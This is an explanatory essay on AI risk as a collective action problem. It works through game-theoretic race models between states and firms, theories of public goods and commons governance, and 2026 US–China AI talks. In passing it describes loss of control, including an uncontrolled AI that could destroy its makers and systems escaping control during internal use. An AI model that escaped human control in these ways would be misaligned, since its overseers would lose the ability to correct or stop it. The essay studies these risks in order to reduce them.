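# Collective action on AI risk across states, firms and social classes

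## What is the collective action problem in AI risk?

A collective action problem arises when every member of a group would gain if all of them acted, but each has a reason not to. With overfishing, for example, every fleet would be better off in the long run if all of them caught less, but each earns more by catching more, whatever the others do. Many dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have a similar structure. The head of an AI company may believe that the industry is moving too fast for safety work to keep up and still press on, because a company that paused alone would lose customers, staff and investors to rivals and barely slow the industry. Heads of government can reason the same way about rival states.

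In *The Free Rider Problem*, the philosopher Garrett Cullity distinguishes collective action problems from coordination problems, in which the parties want the same thing and lack only information. Two friends waiting for each other at different cathedrals have a coordination problem, which a phone call would solve. In a collective action problem, each party may understand the situation perfectly and still have reason not to cooperate. Better engineering therefore cannot remove every AI risk. According to the textbook chapter *Collective Action Problems*, developers and nations that each act rationally can together produce outcomes that none of them wants, even if each AI system is reliable on its own.

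### The main risks, and whose joint action would reduce them

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The actors who matter most are frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models, and the states that host them. All of them would have to follow a common standard of caution, because one careless developer could cause a loss of control even if the rest were careful.

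Misuse is the use of AI to do harm, such as designing a pathogen or breaking into computer networks. A company that refuses dangerous requests protects the public only a little if a rival's model will answer them, so preventing misuse requires developers to act together, including those that publish their models for anyone to download. Conflict is mainly a matter for states. Rival militaries may rush unreliable systems into service, or one government may attack early for fear of falling behind, and only the rivals can agree to stop.

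Economic displacement is the loss of jobs or wages as AI takes over paid work. An employer that keeps its staff while competitors automate will have higher costs than they do. Workers can bargain together, and governments can tax the gains and share them out, though heavy taxes may drive investment to another country. Concentration of power occurs when a few companies, officials or states gain the means to overrule everyone else. It fits the definition of a collective action problem least well, because the people who would hold the power have little to gain from preventing it. The joint action has to come from voters, legislatures, workers and smaller states instead.

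### Public goods, free riders and externalities

A public good is a benefit that nobody can be kept from enjoying and that one person's use does not reduce. One example is a published method for detecting deception by an AI model, which any developer can use without leaving less for others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, applies the idea to safety as a whole. A lower risk of catastrophe protects every country, whether or not it paid for the research.

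A free rider is someone who enjoys a shared benefit without contributing to it, such as a company that adopts its rivals' published safety methods and spends all its own money on making its models more capable. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision. If criminals use a new model to defraud pensioners, the pensioners bear a cost of its release though they neither built nor bought it. Together, these ideas form the standard economic argument that markets supply too little safety, because the company pays for the precautions while most of the benefit goes to others.

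Blomquist and colleagues argue that although a safe outcome may be a public good, many of the means to it are not. Computing power, money and skilled staff are scarce, and whoever has them can withhold them. Some safety techniques also make models more capable, which gives governments a reason to keep those techniques secret from rivals. The ability to withhold these things can hinder cooperation, but it can also help, because a state or company can offer them in trade.

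Cullity distinguishes cases where people must contribute resources from cases where they must restrain themselves. In AI, funding safety research is an example of the first kind, and holding back a dangerous model is an example of the second. The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto described the second kind in 1916, writing that if everyone but one person refrains from some harmful act, the community loses very little and that person gains a good deal. This description fits pollution much better than loss of control of AI, where a single defector might do enormous damage and suffer it too. Whether a rational actor would defect then depends on how it ranks the possible outcomes, which game theory can set out.

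### Three games

Suppose two rival companies or states, A and B, are each deciding whether to hold back a more powerful AI system until safety work catches up or to race ahead. In the tables below, 4 is the best result for a player and 1 the worst, and A's result comes first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A does better by racing in either case, and so does B, so both can be expected to race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Trust does not help, because A would race even if it were certain that B would hold back. For both to hold back, something has to change the payoffs, such as a penalty for racing or future dealings in which B can retaliate.

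| Trust dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each side likes joint restraint best and races only out of fear that the other will. There are two stable outcomes: either both sides hold back or both race, depending on what each expects the other to do. If the numbers are treated as amounts and *p* is the probability, in A's judgement, that B will hold back, then holding back is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. A should hold back whenever *p* is above one half. Verification, meaning checks that a party keeps to what it has agreed, can therefore be enough to end this kind of race.

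| Chicken | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A races | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other. The one who swerves loses face, and a crash is the worst outcome for both. The stable outcomes are the two in which one side races and the other gives way. The earlier calculation now gives the opposite result, so A should race whenever it thinks B is more likely than not to hold back. We should expect each side to try to convince the other that it cannot or will not stop, and occasionally a crash that neither wanted. Assurances of restraint, which are useful in the trust dilemma, invite exploitation here.

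Swapping the 3s and 4s in the prisoner's dilemma table turns it into the trust dilemma, and swapping the 1s and 2s turns it into chicken. The first swap happens if AI rivals come to believe that winning alone is worse than being safe together, perhaps because the winner could lose control of its own system. The second happens if they come to believe that an all-out race is worse than losing. Two governments with the same technology can therefore be in different games because they hold different beliefs about its dangers, and much of the argument over AI policy is about which table is right. Formal models of AI races add details such as the size of a leader's advantage.

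### Why large groups fail and small ones sometimes succeed

The problem gets worse with more than two players. Suppose ten equal companies can each spend $3 million on a safety project that brings every company, including the one paying, $1 million in benefits. A company that pays is $2 million worse off than if it had not, however many others pay. Yet if all ten pay, each receives $10 million in benefits for its $3 million, which leaves it $7 million better off than if none had paid.

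The economist Mancur Olson built a theory of groups on this kind of reasoning in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that rational, self-interested people in a large group will not act to further a shared interest, even if they agree completely on the goal and how to reach it, unless someone compels them or offers each of them a separate reward. Social scientists had commonly assumed that people with a shared interest would act to further it. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who spent much of her career testing Olson's claim, records that it became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

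Olson's rule is that a member will provide the good alone if its fraction of the group's gain, *F*, is greater than *C*/*V*, where *C* is the cost of the good and *V* is the gain to the whole group. In the example, *C*/*V* is 0.3 and each company's share is 0.1, so nobody pays. If one company were large enough to receive 40 percent of the benefit, it would gain $4 million by spending $3 million, so it would pay for the good alone and the other nine would ride free. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and thought it helped explain why large countries carry so much of the burden of NATO and the United Nations.

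Even then, the group gets too little, because the large company stops spending once another dollar brings it less than a dollar of benefit, regardless of what that dollar would have brought the others. Small groups, especially unequal ones, tend to produce some of a public good, but less than their members would all like. In large groups, each member's share of the benefit is so small that nobody contributes without compulsion or selective incentives, which are rewards that go only to those who contribute. Cheap insurance for union members is the usual example. According to The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics, either small numbers or selective incentives are enough to make collective action possible, though it usually takes a long time.

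On this theory, the few frontier AI companies should find it easier to organise than the billions of people their products affect. But Olson noted that firms are rivals in the market, where one firm's sale is another's loss, and natural allies in politics, where a tax cut or a tariff helps them all. So AI companies that cannot agree to slow down may still have no trouble lobbying together over a safety law.

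Real people have motives other than their own material gain, the only one Olson gives his actors. Cullity notes that most people want to think well of themselves and have others think well of them, which makes them more willing to contribute, especially where others can see what they do. The effect weakens as groups grow. People also hate being taken advantage of, and may refuse to contribute to something worth their while because others are getting it free. A company's board or a government facing an election can feel that resentment just as strongly.

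### Hardin's commons and Ostrom's reply

Three years after Olson's book, the ecologist Garrett Hardin published "The Tragedy of the Commons", which describes a pasture open to all. A herder who adds an animal keeps all the profit from it but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so every herder keeps adding animals until the grass is gone. Safety is a public good and, unlike grass, is not used up when someone benefits from it. But AI developers face the same incentive as the herders, because a developer that releases a model early keeps the profit and bears only a fraction of the added danger.

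In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom described fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed for generations under their own rules. She used this evidence to dispute many readers' conclusion that only the state or private ownership could save a commons. Shui Yan Tang, working in the same research programme, found that 18 of 25 farmer-run irrigation systems performed well. Laboratory experiments by Ostrom, Roy Gardner and James Walker helped to show why. The researchers gave groups of eight people tokens to invest in a shared resource that paid less per token as the group invested more. A group would have earned most by investing 36 tokens in total. Game theory predicted that selfish players would invest 64, and players who could not talk to one another invested even more. When players could talk, they overused the resource less and earned more, although their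 promises were not binding.

The long-lived commons had several features in common:

- Everyone knew who had the right to use the resource and where it ended.
- The rules suited local conditions, and those who gained more also paid more.
- Most of the people under the rules had a say in changing them.
- Monitors who were users themselves, or who answered to the users, watched both behaviour and the state of the resource.
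- Penalties began small and rose with repeated offences.
- Disputes had a quick and cheap hearing.
- The government accepted the users' right to make rules.
- Larger resources had several layers of organisation, one inside another.

Frontier AI meets some of these conditions, since its developers are few, know one another and communicate. Monitoring is much harder, because a company can hide a training method or a test result far more easily than a fisherman can hide a boat. The condition that the people affected have a say is harder still to meet. Ostrom's irrigators governed water they themselves used, whereas an agreement among AI developers would govern risks to people who have no say in it, so the developers could keep to the agreement and still serve the public badly.

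### Between states, between companies, between classes

The problem involves divisions between states, between companies and between social classes. States compete for military and economic strength, and no world government exists to enforce agreements among them. Companies compete for customers, capital and talent, but they are subject to governments, at least at home. The division between classes is different because classes differ both in what they stand to gain from AI and in how much influence they have over it.

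Social class here means a group defined by its place in the economy, such as owners of capital, salaried professionals or low-paid workers. Karl Marx's definition was narrower. Olson explains that Marx sorted people by whether they owned productive property, not by income or prestige, because owners gain or lose together as wages and prices change, and so do workers. The wider definition still considers where people's income comes from, but it can also separate a programmer from a warehouse worker, who both live on wages but have very different prospects under AI. Classes also cross borders. A shareholder in London and one in California may have more in common over AI profits than either has with the people who clean their offices.

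Marx expected classes to fight for their interests, but Olson thought Marx's own premises ruled this out. A worker who would benefit from a new government will benefit whether or not he takes risks for it, so a rational and selfish worker won't take part. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes workers will restrain AI as a class. It also applies to owners, but less severely where a few of them hold most of the stake.

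Class raises the deeper question of whether there is a collective action problem at all. Cullity's example is climate change. Among nations that last for centuries, it is a free rider problem, since all of them end up worse off. Among living individuals it may not be, because the old and rich can leave the harms to the young and the future poor, and would not themselves be better off if everyone cut emissions. The same may be true of AI risks that would spare many people, such as unemployment, but not of extinction. If the people who profit from rapid development can leave the losses to others, they gain nothing from joint restraint, and no amount of trust or verification will give them a reason to want it.

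### What kinds of solution exist

*Collective action on artificial intelligence* (de Neufville and Baum, 2021) combines the social science of collective action with a scattered literature on AI. It distinguishes AI problems by whether individual and collective interests diverge, as in a dangerous race, or largely converge, as in the choice of a common technical platform; by the type of good at stake; and by whether the result depends on one actor or many. Much of the review covers races, both near-term races over military uses and the longer race towards AI that matches or exceeds human ability. De Neufville and Baum argue that a race can bring useful technology sooner, but becomes dangerous when the wish to be first conflicts with the general interest in safety.

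The review groups the remedies into government regulation, private markets and community self-organising. A law requiring safety tests is regulation, an insurer charging careless developers more is a market remedy, and a standard that companies draw up and police among themselves is self-organisation of the kind Ostrom studied. In his summary of the review, de Neufville says that none of these is a complete solution and recommends a mixture, adding that much will depend on how open developers are about their technology. The advice is sensible but incomplete where states are concerned. Regulation is the most direct remedy for a prisoner's dilemma, but it requires an authority above the players. Governments can fill that role for companies, but states have no such authority above them.

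Even where that authority exists, it may not want to act. In *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, published in Just Security while the European Union's AI Act was still a draft, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman argues that the actors best able to rein in AI are the least inclined to do so, while those who most want rules have the least power to impose them. First, power has moved from public to private hands. Universities released most machine-learning models in 2014, but by 2022 industry produced all but three of the dozens of significant models tracked by Stanford's AI Index. Second, most governments fear that strict rules will drive innovation abroad. Third, international bodies already struggle with climate change and have little room for the companies that dominate AI. Chesterman acknowledges that the largest companies do call for regulation, but suspects that they partly hope for friendly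 rules that raise their competitors' costs.

This is compatible with Olson's rule that the biggest member of a group is the most likely to act for everybody, because the rule measures size by a member's share of the benefit. A leading AI company has much of the control over AI risk but gets only a tiny share of the benefit from reducing it, because that benefit is spread across humanity. Slowing down would also cost the company heavily. A great power gets a larger share of the benefit. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output and would suffer a similar share of the damage from many global disasters, so it has a reason to pay for some safety even if nobody else does. Blomquist and colleagues accept that states may act in this way, but warn that great powers making such decisions alone may set off more racing.

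## When does self-interest lead rivals to slow down?

A great power that would suffer a large share of any AI disaster has some reason to be careful even if nobody else is. The strength of that reason depends on how much the disaster would harm the state, how much its own haste adds to the danger, and what it would gain by winning the race. An example with invented numbers shows how these combine.

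### A race between two states

Suppose two equally capable states, A and B, can each race to build a powerful AI system or pause. If only one races, it wins, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0. If both pause, each gets 1/2. Each state that races has an independent 15 percent chance of causing a disaster, so the probability of disaster is 0.15 if one races and 1 − 0.85², or 0.2775, if both do. A disaster destroys the prize and leaves each state with a payoff of −*C*. If *C* is 3, for example, the loss is three times the gain from winning. The table gives A's expected payoffs, and B's are the same with the roles reversed.

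| A's payoff | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0.5 | −0.15*C* |
| A races | 0.85 − 0.15*C* | 0.36 − 0.2775*C* |

If B pauses, A does better by racing when 0.85 − 0.15*C* is greater than 0.5, or when *C* is below 2.33. If B races, A may suffer a disaster even if it pauses, and A does better by racing when *C* is below 2.83. The second threshold is higher because pausing while B races removes a little less danger and gives up a little more of the expected prize.

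When *C* is below 2.33, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each races whatever the other does, though both would prefer a joint pause. Between 2.33 and 2.83 they are in a trust dilemma, where each should do what it expects the other to do. Above 2.83 each does better by pausing whatever the other does, so they need no agreement. In the middle range, the trust required falls quickly as *C* rises. When *C* is 2.4, A should pause only if it thinks B is at least 85 percent likely to pause. When *C* is 2.7, 24 percent is enough.

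### Leaders who bear only part of the cost

So far each state has acted as if one person received all its gains and suffered all its losses. Now suppose its leaders get the full value of winning but bear only a share *q* of the cost of a disaster, *C*, because the rest falls on people who had no say. The leaders will act as if the cost were *qC*. If *C* is 4 and they bear all of it, they pause whatever the rival does. If *q* is 0.5, the cost to them is 2, which is below 2.33, so both states race again.

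This is risk shifting, which means arranging for others to bear the possible losses from a decision. The technology and the danger have not changed, but the leaders are back in a prisoner's dilemma. With *C* at 4, they pause whatever the rival does only if they bear at least 71 percent of the losses, and they race whatever the rival does if they bear less than 58 percent.

Leaders in this position would still welcome an enforceable agreement, because with *q* at 0.5 they can expect −0.19 from a joint race and 0.5 from a joint pause. The race is worth less partly because a disaster destroys the prize. If leaders could keep the prize and leave all the losses to others, as in Cullity's climate example, a joint race and a joint pause would each be worth 0.5 to them, and they would have no reason to negotiate.

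### From cutting corners to a moratorium

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in AI & Society in 2016) presents the first formal model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended; otherwise there is a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams.

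If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of *µ*/(*en*), capped at 1 (full safety), where *n* is the number of teams. With *µ* and *e* both at 1, the probability of disaster is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. Halving the enmity, *e*, between the two teams removes the risk.

Surprisingly, more information can make disaster more likely. If *µ* is 2 and the two teams have an enmity of 1, teams that know neither their own capability nor their rival's take no risks. The probability of disaster rises to 33 percent if each team knows its own capability, and to 42 percent if each also knows the other's, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

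Enmity in this model also reflects how bad a disaster would be. If winning is worth 1, losing 0 and disaster −*C*, as in the illustration, then *e* = 1/(1 + *C*). When *C* is 4, enmity is only 0.2. So even in the original model, teams that fear disaster more take fewer risks.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) uses this kind of reasoning against Americans who want a crash programme to build superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every domain. Supporters assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. The paper accepts both assumptions and argues that they make racing self-defeating. A rival that expected the United States to dominate it would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system able to overwhelm any army could kill its makers if they lost control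 of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge could overthrow their own democracy. States that understood these dangers would be in a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

Katzke and Futerman also show how a frightened state might race anyway. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad, so it builds. Anything that cut the 20 percent to less than 10 would reverse the decision. This is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could work even if it were far from perfect. They say that less trust is required as joint restraint becomes more attractive relative to joint racing. Strictly, the trust required depends on how the payoffs from restraint and racing compare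 for each choice the rival might make, but in the illustration a larger *C* both makes joint restraint relatively more attractive and lowers the trust required.

The weakest step is the claim that a Chinese victory would be just as bad as losing control. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. If the 20 percent were purely a risk of Chinese domination, and the United States thought domination less than half as bad as destruction, it would hold back. But seeing domination as less bad than destruction can also encourage racing, because a state that races and loses then has less to fear.

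A moratorium, or agreed halt, is the subject of Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. Their model has four variables:

- the capability gap between a frontrunner and a laggard;
- the winner's advantage, *W*, which is 1 if the loser gets nothing and 0 if it does as well as the winner;
- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, with a safe victory worth 1;
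- the uncertainty about what it would take to build superintelligence, *σ*.

Each state chooses either to pause or to race. If a state that paused wins, there is no risk of disaster. If a state that raced wins, the risk is 15 percent, a figure Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but less so when *σ* is high. The model produces four worlds. In Safe Harmony both states pause, and in Preemption both race. In Trust they face a trust dilemma, where each prefers to pause if the other does and to race if the other races. In Subversion the frontrunner pauses because it is likely to win anyway and fears disaster, while the laggard races to overtake it.

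For two equal states with *W* at 1 and *σ* at 0.1, their formulas give Preemption when *C* is below 1.59, Trust when it is between 1.59 and 8.86, and Safe Harmony above that. Doubling *σ* lowers the two thresholds to 0.76 and 2.16, because cutting corners then gives less of an advantage. Reducing *W* to 0.7 instead lowers them to 0.81 and 5.9, because losing is less harmful. Subversion occurs only when one state is ahead. If the frontrunner would win an equal contest 88 percent of the time, it pauses whatever the laggard does once *C* passes 1.35, but the laggard keeps racing until *C* passes 3.56. A clear American lead could therefore make the United States more cautious and China less so.

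The trust dilemma covers a much wider range here than in the illustration because only the winner's safety level affects the risk. A state that pauses while its rival races gives up most of its chance of winning and makes the world safer only if it wins anyway. In the illustration, every state that races adds its own danger, so pausing does more good even if the rival keeps racing.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) goes further and concludes that no disaster is bad enough to stop a race once it is under way. To see why, suppose in the illustration that a second racer adds no danger, so the probability of disaster is 0.15 whether one state races or both do. If its rival races, A then gets 0.425 − 0.15*C* by racing and −0.15*C* by pausing. The expected loss from disaster is the same either way, so A races however large *C* is. Tan uses the term "suicide region"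 for the conditions in which rivals deploy a system even though they expect to lose by it, and finds that this region grows as the disaster gets worse.

Tan contrasts this with work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the research organisation RAND. In their model, the players choose before a race begins, and restraint can be stable if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. The two results are compatible. Even in the altered illustration, A does better by pausing if B pauses and *C* is above 2.33. So Tan's argument explains why fear alone will not stop a race in progress, but it doesn't rule out stopping together. Tan proposes two remedies that avoid the cancellation, a penalty that falls only on the reckless party and a guaranteed share of the prize for the loser.

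### Keeping pace with safety

Real companies can change speed at any time and respond to their rivals. The economists Fudenberg and Koh modeled this in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), after several heads of AI companies endorsed pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. They ask when firms that care only about profit would pace themselves without being forced.

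In the model, two firms each choose a speed of development at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race). A firm's capability is the total of its past development, and the frontier is the leading firm's capability. The safety threshold represents the progress of safety research and public institutions, and rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, the firms face a hazard, meaning a risk of disaster per unit of time, which stays the same or rises as the gap widens. The danger continues during a pause until the threshold reaches the frontier. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

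A firm's own progress makes its profit grow at a rate *α* and its rival's progress reduces it at a smaller rate *β*. If both advance together at full speed, their profits therefore grow at *α* − *β*. Now suppose both firms are level and exactly on the safety threshold. They can pace, developing at speed *g* with no danger, or they can race and face a hazard that may grow as they pull away from safety. To compare the two, Fudenberg and Koh calculate an effective hazard, *λ*, which is the constant hazard that would make an endless race worth the same to the firms. If they discount future profits at a rate *r*, each firm's expected profits, per unit of its starting profit, are

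- 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)) if both pace;
- 1/(*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*) if both race.

Joint pacing is at least as good as joint racing when the effective hazard *λ*, which is the danger that racing adds, is at least (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the extra profit growth that racing brings. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, *α* is 2, *β* is 1, *g* is 0.5 and *r* is 3, so *λ* must be at least 0.5. It is 0.9, and each firm gets 0.40 from pacing and 0.34 from racing.

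This condition tells us which outcome the firms would prefer, but they may not reach it. What can last in equilibrium, when neither firm gains by changing its own strategy, depends on two cutoffs:

| Effective hazard | In the example | What can last |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1.0 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Above 1.0 | Pacing, but not a race by both firms from every position |

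The lower cutoff matches the condition for preferring joint pacing because only the frontier affects the danger. A firm that races alone faces the same hazard as in a joint race and earns at least as much. Each firm can therefore guarantee itself the value of a joint race, and will break any arrangement worth less. The upper cutoff depends on whether a leading firm would gain by slowing down for a while against a rival that always races. The leader would give up its own profit growth, (1 − *g*)*α*, and the rival's progress would hurt it either way, so *β* does not affect the cutoff. With an effective hazard of 0.9, both firms would earn 16 percent more by pacing together, but neither can gain by slowing down if the other is sure to race.

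Two firms that start level on the threshold do not face a prisoner's dilemma in any of the three regions, because each sees at once if the other speeds up and can respond. Pacing can therefore last whenever both prefer it. In the lowest region both firms prefer the race, so there is no collective action problem between them. Their interests conflict with everyone else's, because the firms count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted some of the losses to society. This matches the earlier share-of-cost result, in a richer model.

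Faster safety research helps because firms lose less by waiting. Suppose the hazard is 0.45 whenever the frontier is above the threshold, with *α* and *β* as before. If *g* is 0.5, only racing can last. If *g* rises to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and a permanent race is no longer an equilibrium. When the frontier is already far above the threshold, even firms willing to pace will race on, because pausing would leave them in danger for a long time with no growth in profits. Nobody has measured *α*, *β*, *g* or the hazard for real AI companies, so we cannot use the model to determine which region they are in.

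### Hidden progress and slow news

AI companies have internal models that their rivals cannot see. Fudenberg and Koh therefore consider a version in which a model becomes public only after a lag, *L*. A firm that secretly breaks a pacing arrangement develops at speed 1 while its rival continues at *g*. By the time the rival finds out, the cheat has a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). Both firms have the same top speed, so the rival can never close this lead if the cheat keeps racing. The rival can still retaliate by racing, but that threat is weaker when the cheat can keep its lead.

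Between the two cutoffs, pacing can last only if the lag is short enough. With the earlier numbers and a constant hazard of 0.9, Fudenberg and Koh's formula limits the lag to about 0.61 units of time, during which a firm that cheated would gain a lead of about 0.3 units of capability. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails at any lag, and above the upper one, it can last at any lag. The model assumes that hidden systems do no harm until release. This understates the risk, because firms could lose control of a system while using it internally.

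Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could commit to revealing their internal progress, perhaps through an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with employee-like access to the company. Cheating is less profitable when rivals can learn of it and respond. Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes races more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose a safety level once and cannot respond to one another, so learning that a rival is close only makes them more reckless.

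Learning sooner that a rival has stopped does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can stop only once, permanently, and that learn of a rival's stop after a random delay. Each firm suspects that the other may be a type that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At intermediate levels of trust, they may stop immediately or race to ruin, and faster detection can at first make things worse because it tempts each firm to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Stopping immediately becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

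### A comparison with earlier weapons

States have limited nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, though imperfectly. The engineer Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that AI is worse placed for such limits on most of eight dimensions. His ratings, in brief, are:

| | Chemical and biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | Transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Limited | High | Extreme |
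| Main motive | Military | Military | Military and economic |
| Separating civilian from military use | Hard | Hard, but enrichment is partly visible | Impossible |
| Verification | Inspections for chemical weapons, none for biological | Materials can be observed | Software is hard to observe, large computing centres less so |
| Reputation | Taboo | Stigma and prestige | Prestige |
| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | Partial | None |
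| Barriers to entry | Moderate | Very high | High at the frontier, lower for copying |
| Time to reach a treaty | Decades | Decades | Possibly much less |

The last row may be the most worrying. Armies used chemical weapons on a large scale in 1915, but governments didn't agree on a comprehensive ban until 1993. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after Hiroshima. In both cases governments had seen the weapons used before they agreed on limits, whereas with an AI system that might escape control, they would have to agree before anyone deployed it. But Dasdan concedes that the shorter time for AI is a conjecture, and that all of the ratings are his own judgements.

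The ratings probably overstate the case, because the first three rows largely repeat one fact, that AI is useful for almost everything. Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but think a superintelligence project would be easier to limit because it would need enormous, visible data centres and would not yet be part of the ordinary economy. But their distinction is hard to apply as long as the companies most likely to build superintelligence also sell everyday AI products.

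More seriously, none of the eight dimensions covers who suffers if the technology goes wrong. An uncontrolled AI system could destroy the state that built it, and in the models this danger to the winner can make restraint rational. Dasdan discusses the danger elsewhere in his paper, and leaves open whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. He also lists evidence that would count against his argument, such as a verified voluntary pause of at least twelve months by the major developers, or a global limit on computing power enforced without cheating.

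### Do rivals see the same game?

Most of these models have two players, and more players usually make restraint harder. In the illustration, five states that all pause would get 1/5 each, so a state that breaks ranks has more to gain. The harm from a disaster would have to exceed 4.33, compared with 2.33 for two states, before a joint pause could hold. Roussel and colleagues defend using two players by pointing to how concentrated computing power and talent are, and expect more states to become serious contenders later. Good information can partly offset the effect of adding players. Fudenberg and Koh say their result extends to any number of firms if each immediately sees when another stops. A firm that stops knows the rest will notice and have the same reason to follow.

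The interests of a state's leaders can also differ from those of the state. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American governing party faces a presidential election every four years, and may make choices that help it win but harm the country in the long run. The share-of-cost calculation is one simple way to represent this, but leaders may also receive only part of the gains. If they do, their choices depend on their share of the losses relative to their share of the gains. A leader who gets a tenth of the gains and a tenth of the losses makes the same choices as one who gets all of both.

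The payoffs are guesses. The illustration assumes that each racer adds a 15 percent risk and that everyone knows this. A government that puts the figure at 5 percent would race whatever its rival did unless *C* exceeded 9. One that puts it at 30 percent would pause whatever its rival did if *C* exceeded 1.17. If *C* is 4, the first races and the second pauses, and neither is irrational. Inspectors can show that a rival is keeping its word by counting chips in a data centre, but they cannot settle a disagreement about how dangerous the technology is.

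Rivals may also disagree about who is ahead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side may think the balance of power favours it. In the illustration, if each state believed, at least one of them wrongly, that it had a 70 percent chance of winning a race, racing would be the best reply to a racing rival until *C* reached 3.97 instead of 2.83.

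The United States and China may not agree that they are racing. President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", while Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States could provoke the race it fears by assuming that China will race. In the illustration with *C* at 2.5, a state should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 63 percent likely to pause. An American government that reasons from Trump's slogan will put that likelihood far below 63 percent, whatever China intends.

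Roussel and colleagues are more hopeful because they think the perceived cost of losing control is rising. Their evidence includes open letters from leading researchers, new government safety institutes and a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61 percent of Americans said AI poses risks to humanity. These are signs of concern among scientists, officials and the public, but that concern may not reach the people who make the decision. A leader who puts the risk at 5 percent and expects to bear half the cost would race against a pausing rival until *C* reached 18.

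## Can the United States and China restrain each other?

Before the autumn of 2026, the United States and China had agreed on very little about AI. Their officials met once in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Talks resumed in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations, in what China's commerce ministry called the first AI dialogue under that arrangement, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month Xi made a state visit to Washington. On 26 September, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

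### What the two governments agreed

The two official statements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", with the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese government announced an "AI Dialogue" with the same purpose and the next exchange "in November 2026". Both governments promised a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's name for AI of every kind, not only for systems that greatly exceed human ability. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use the term. The Chinese statement still used "AI".

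Neither statement defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what notice each side would give the other. Someone involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side told Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, that time had been very short in September, so the two countries planned to take up the specifics in November. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* lists open questions, including what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, which incidents a government must report and how fast, and what should happen if it doesn't.

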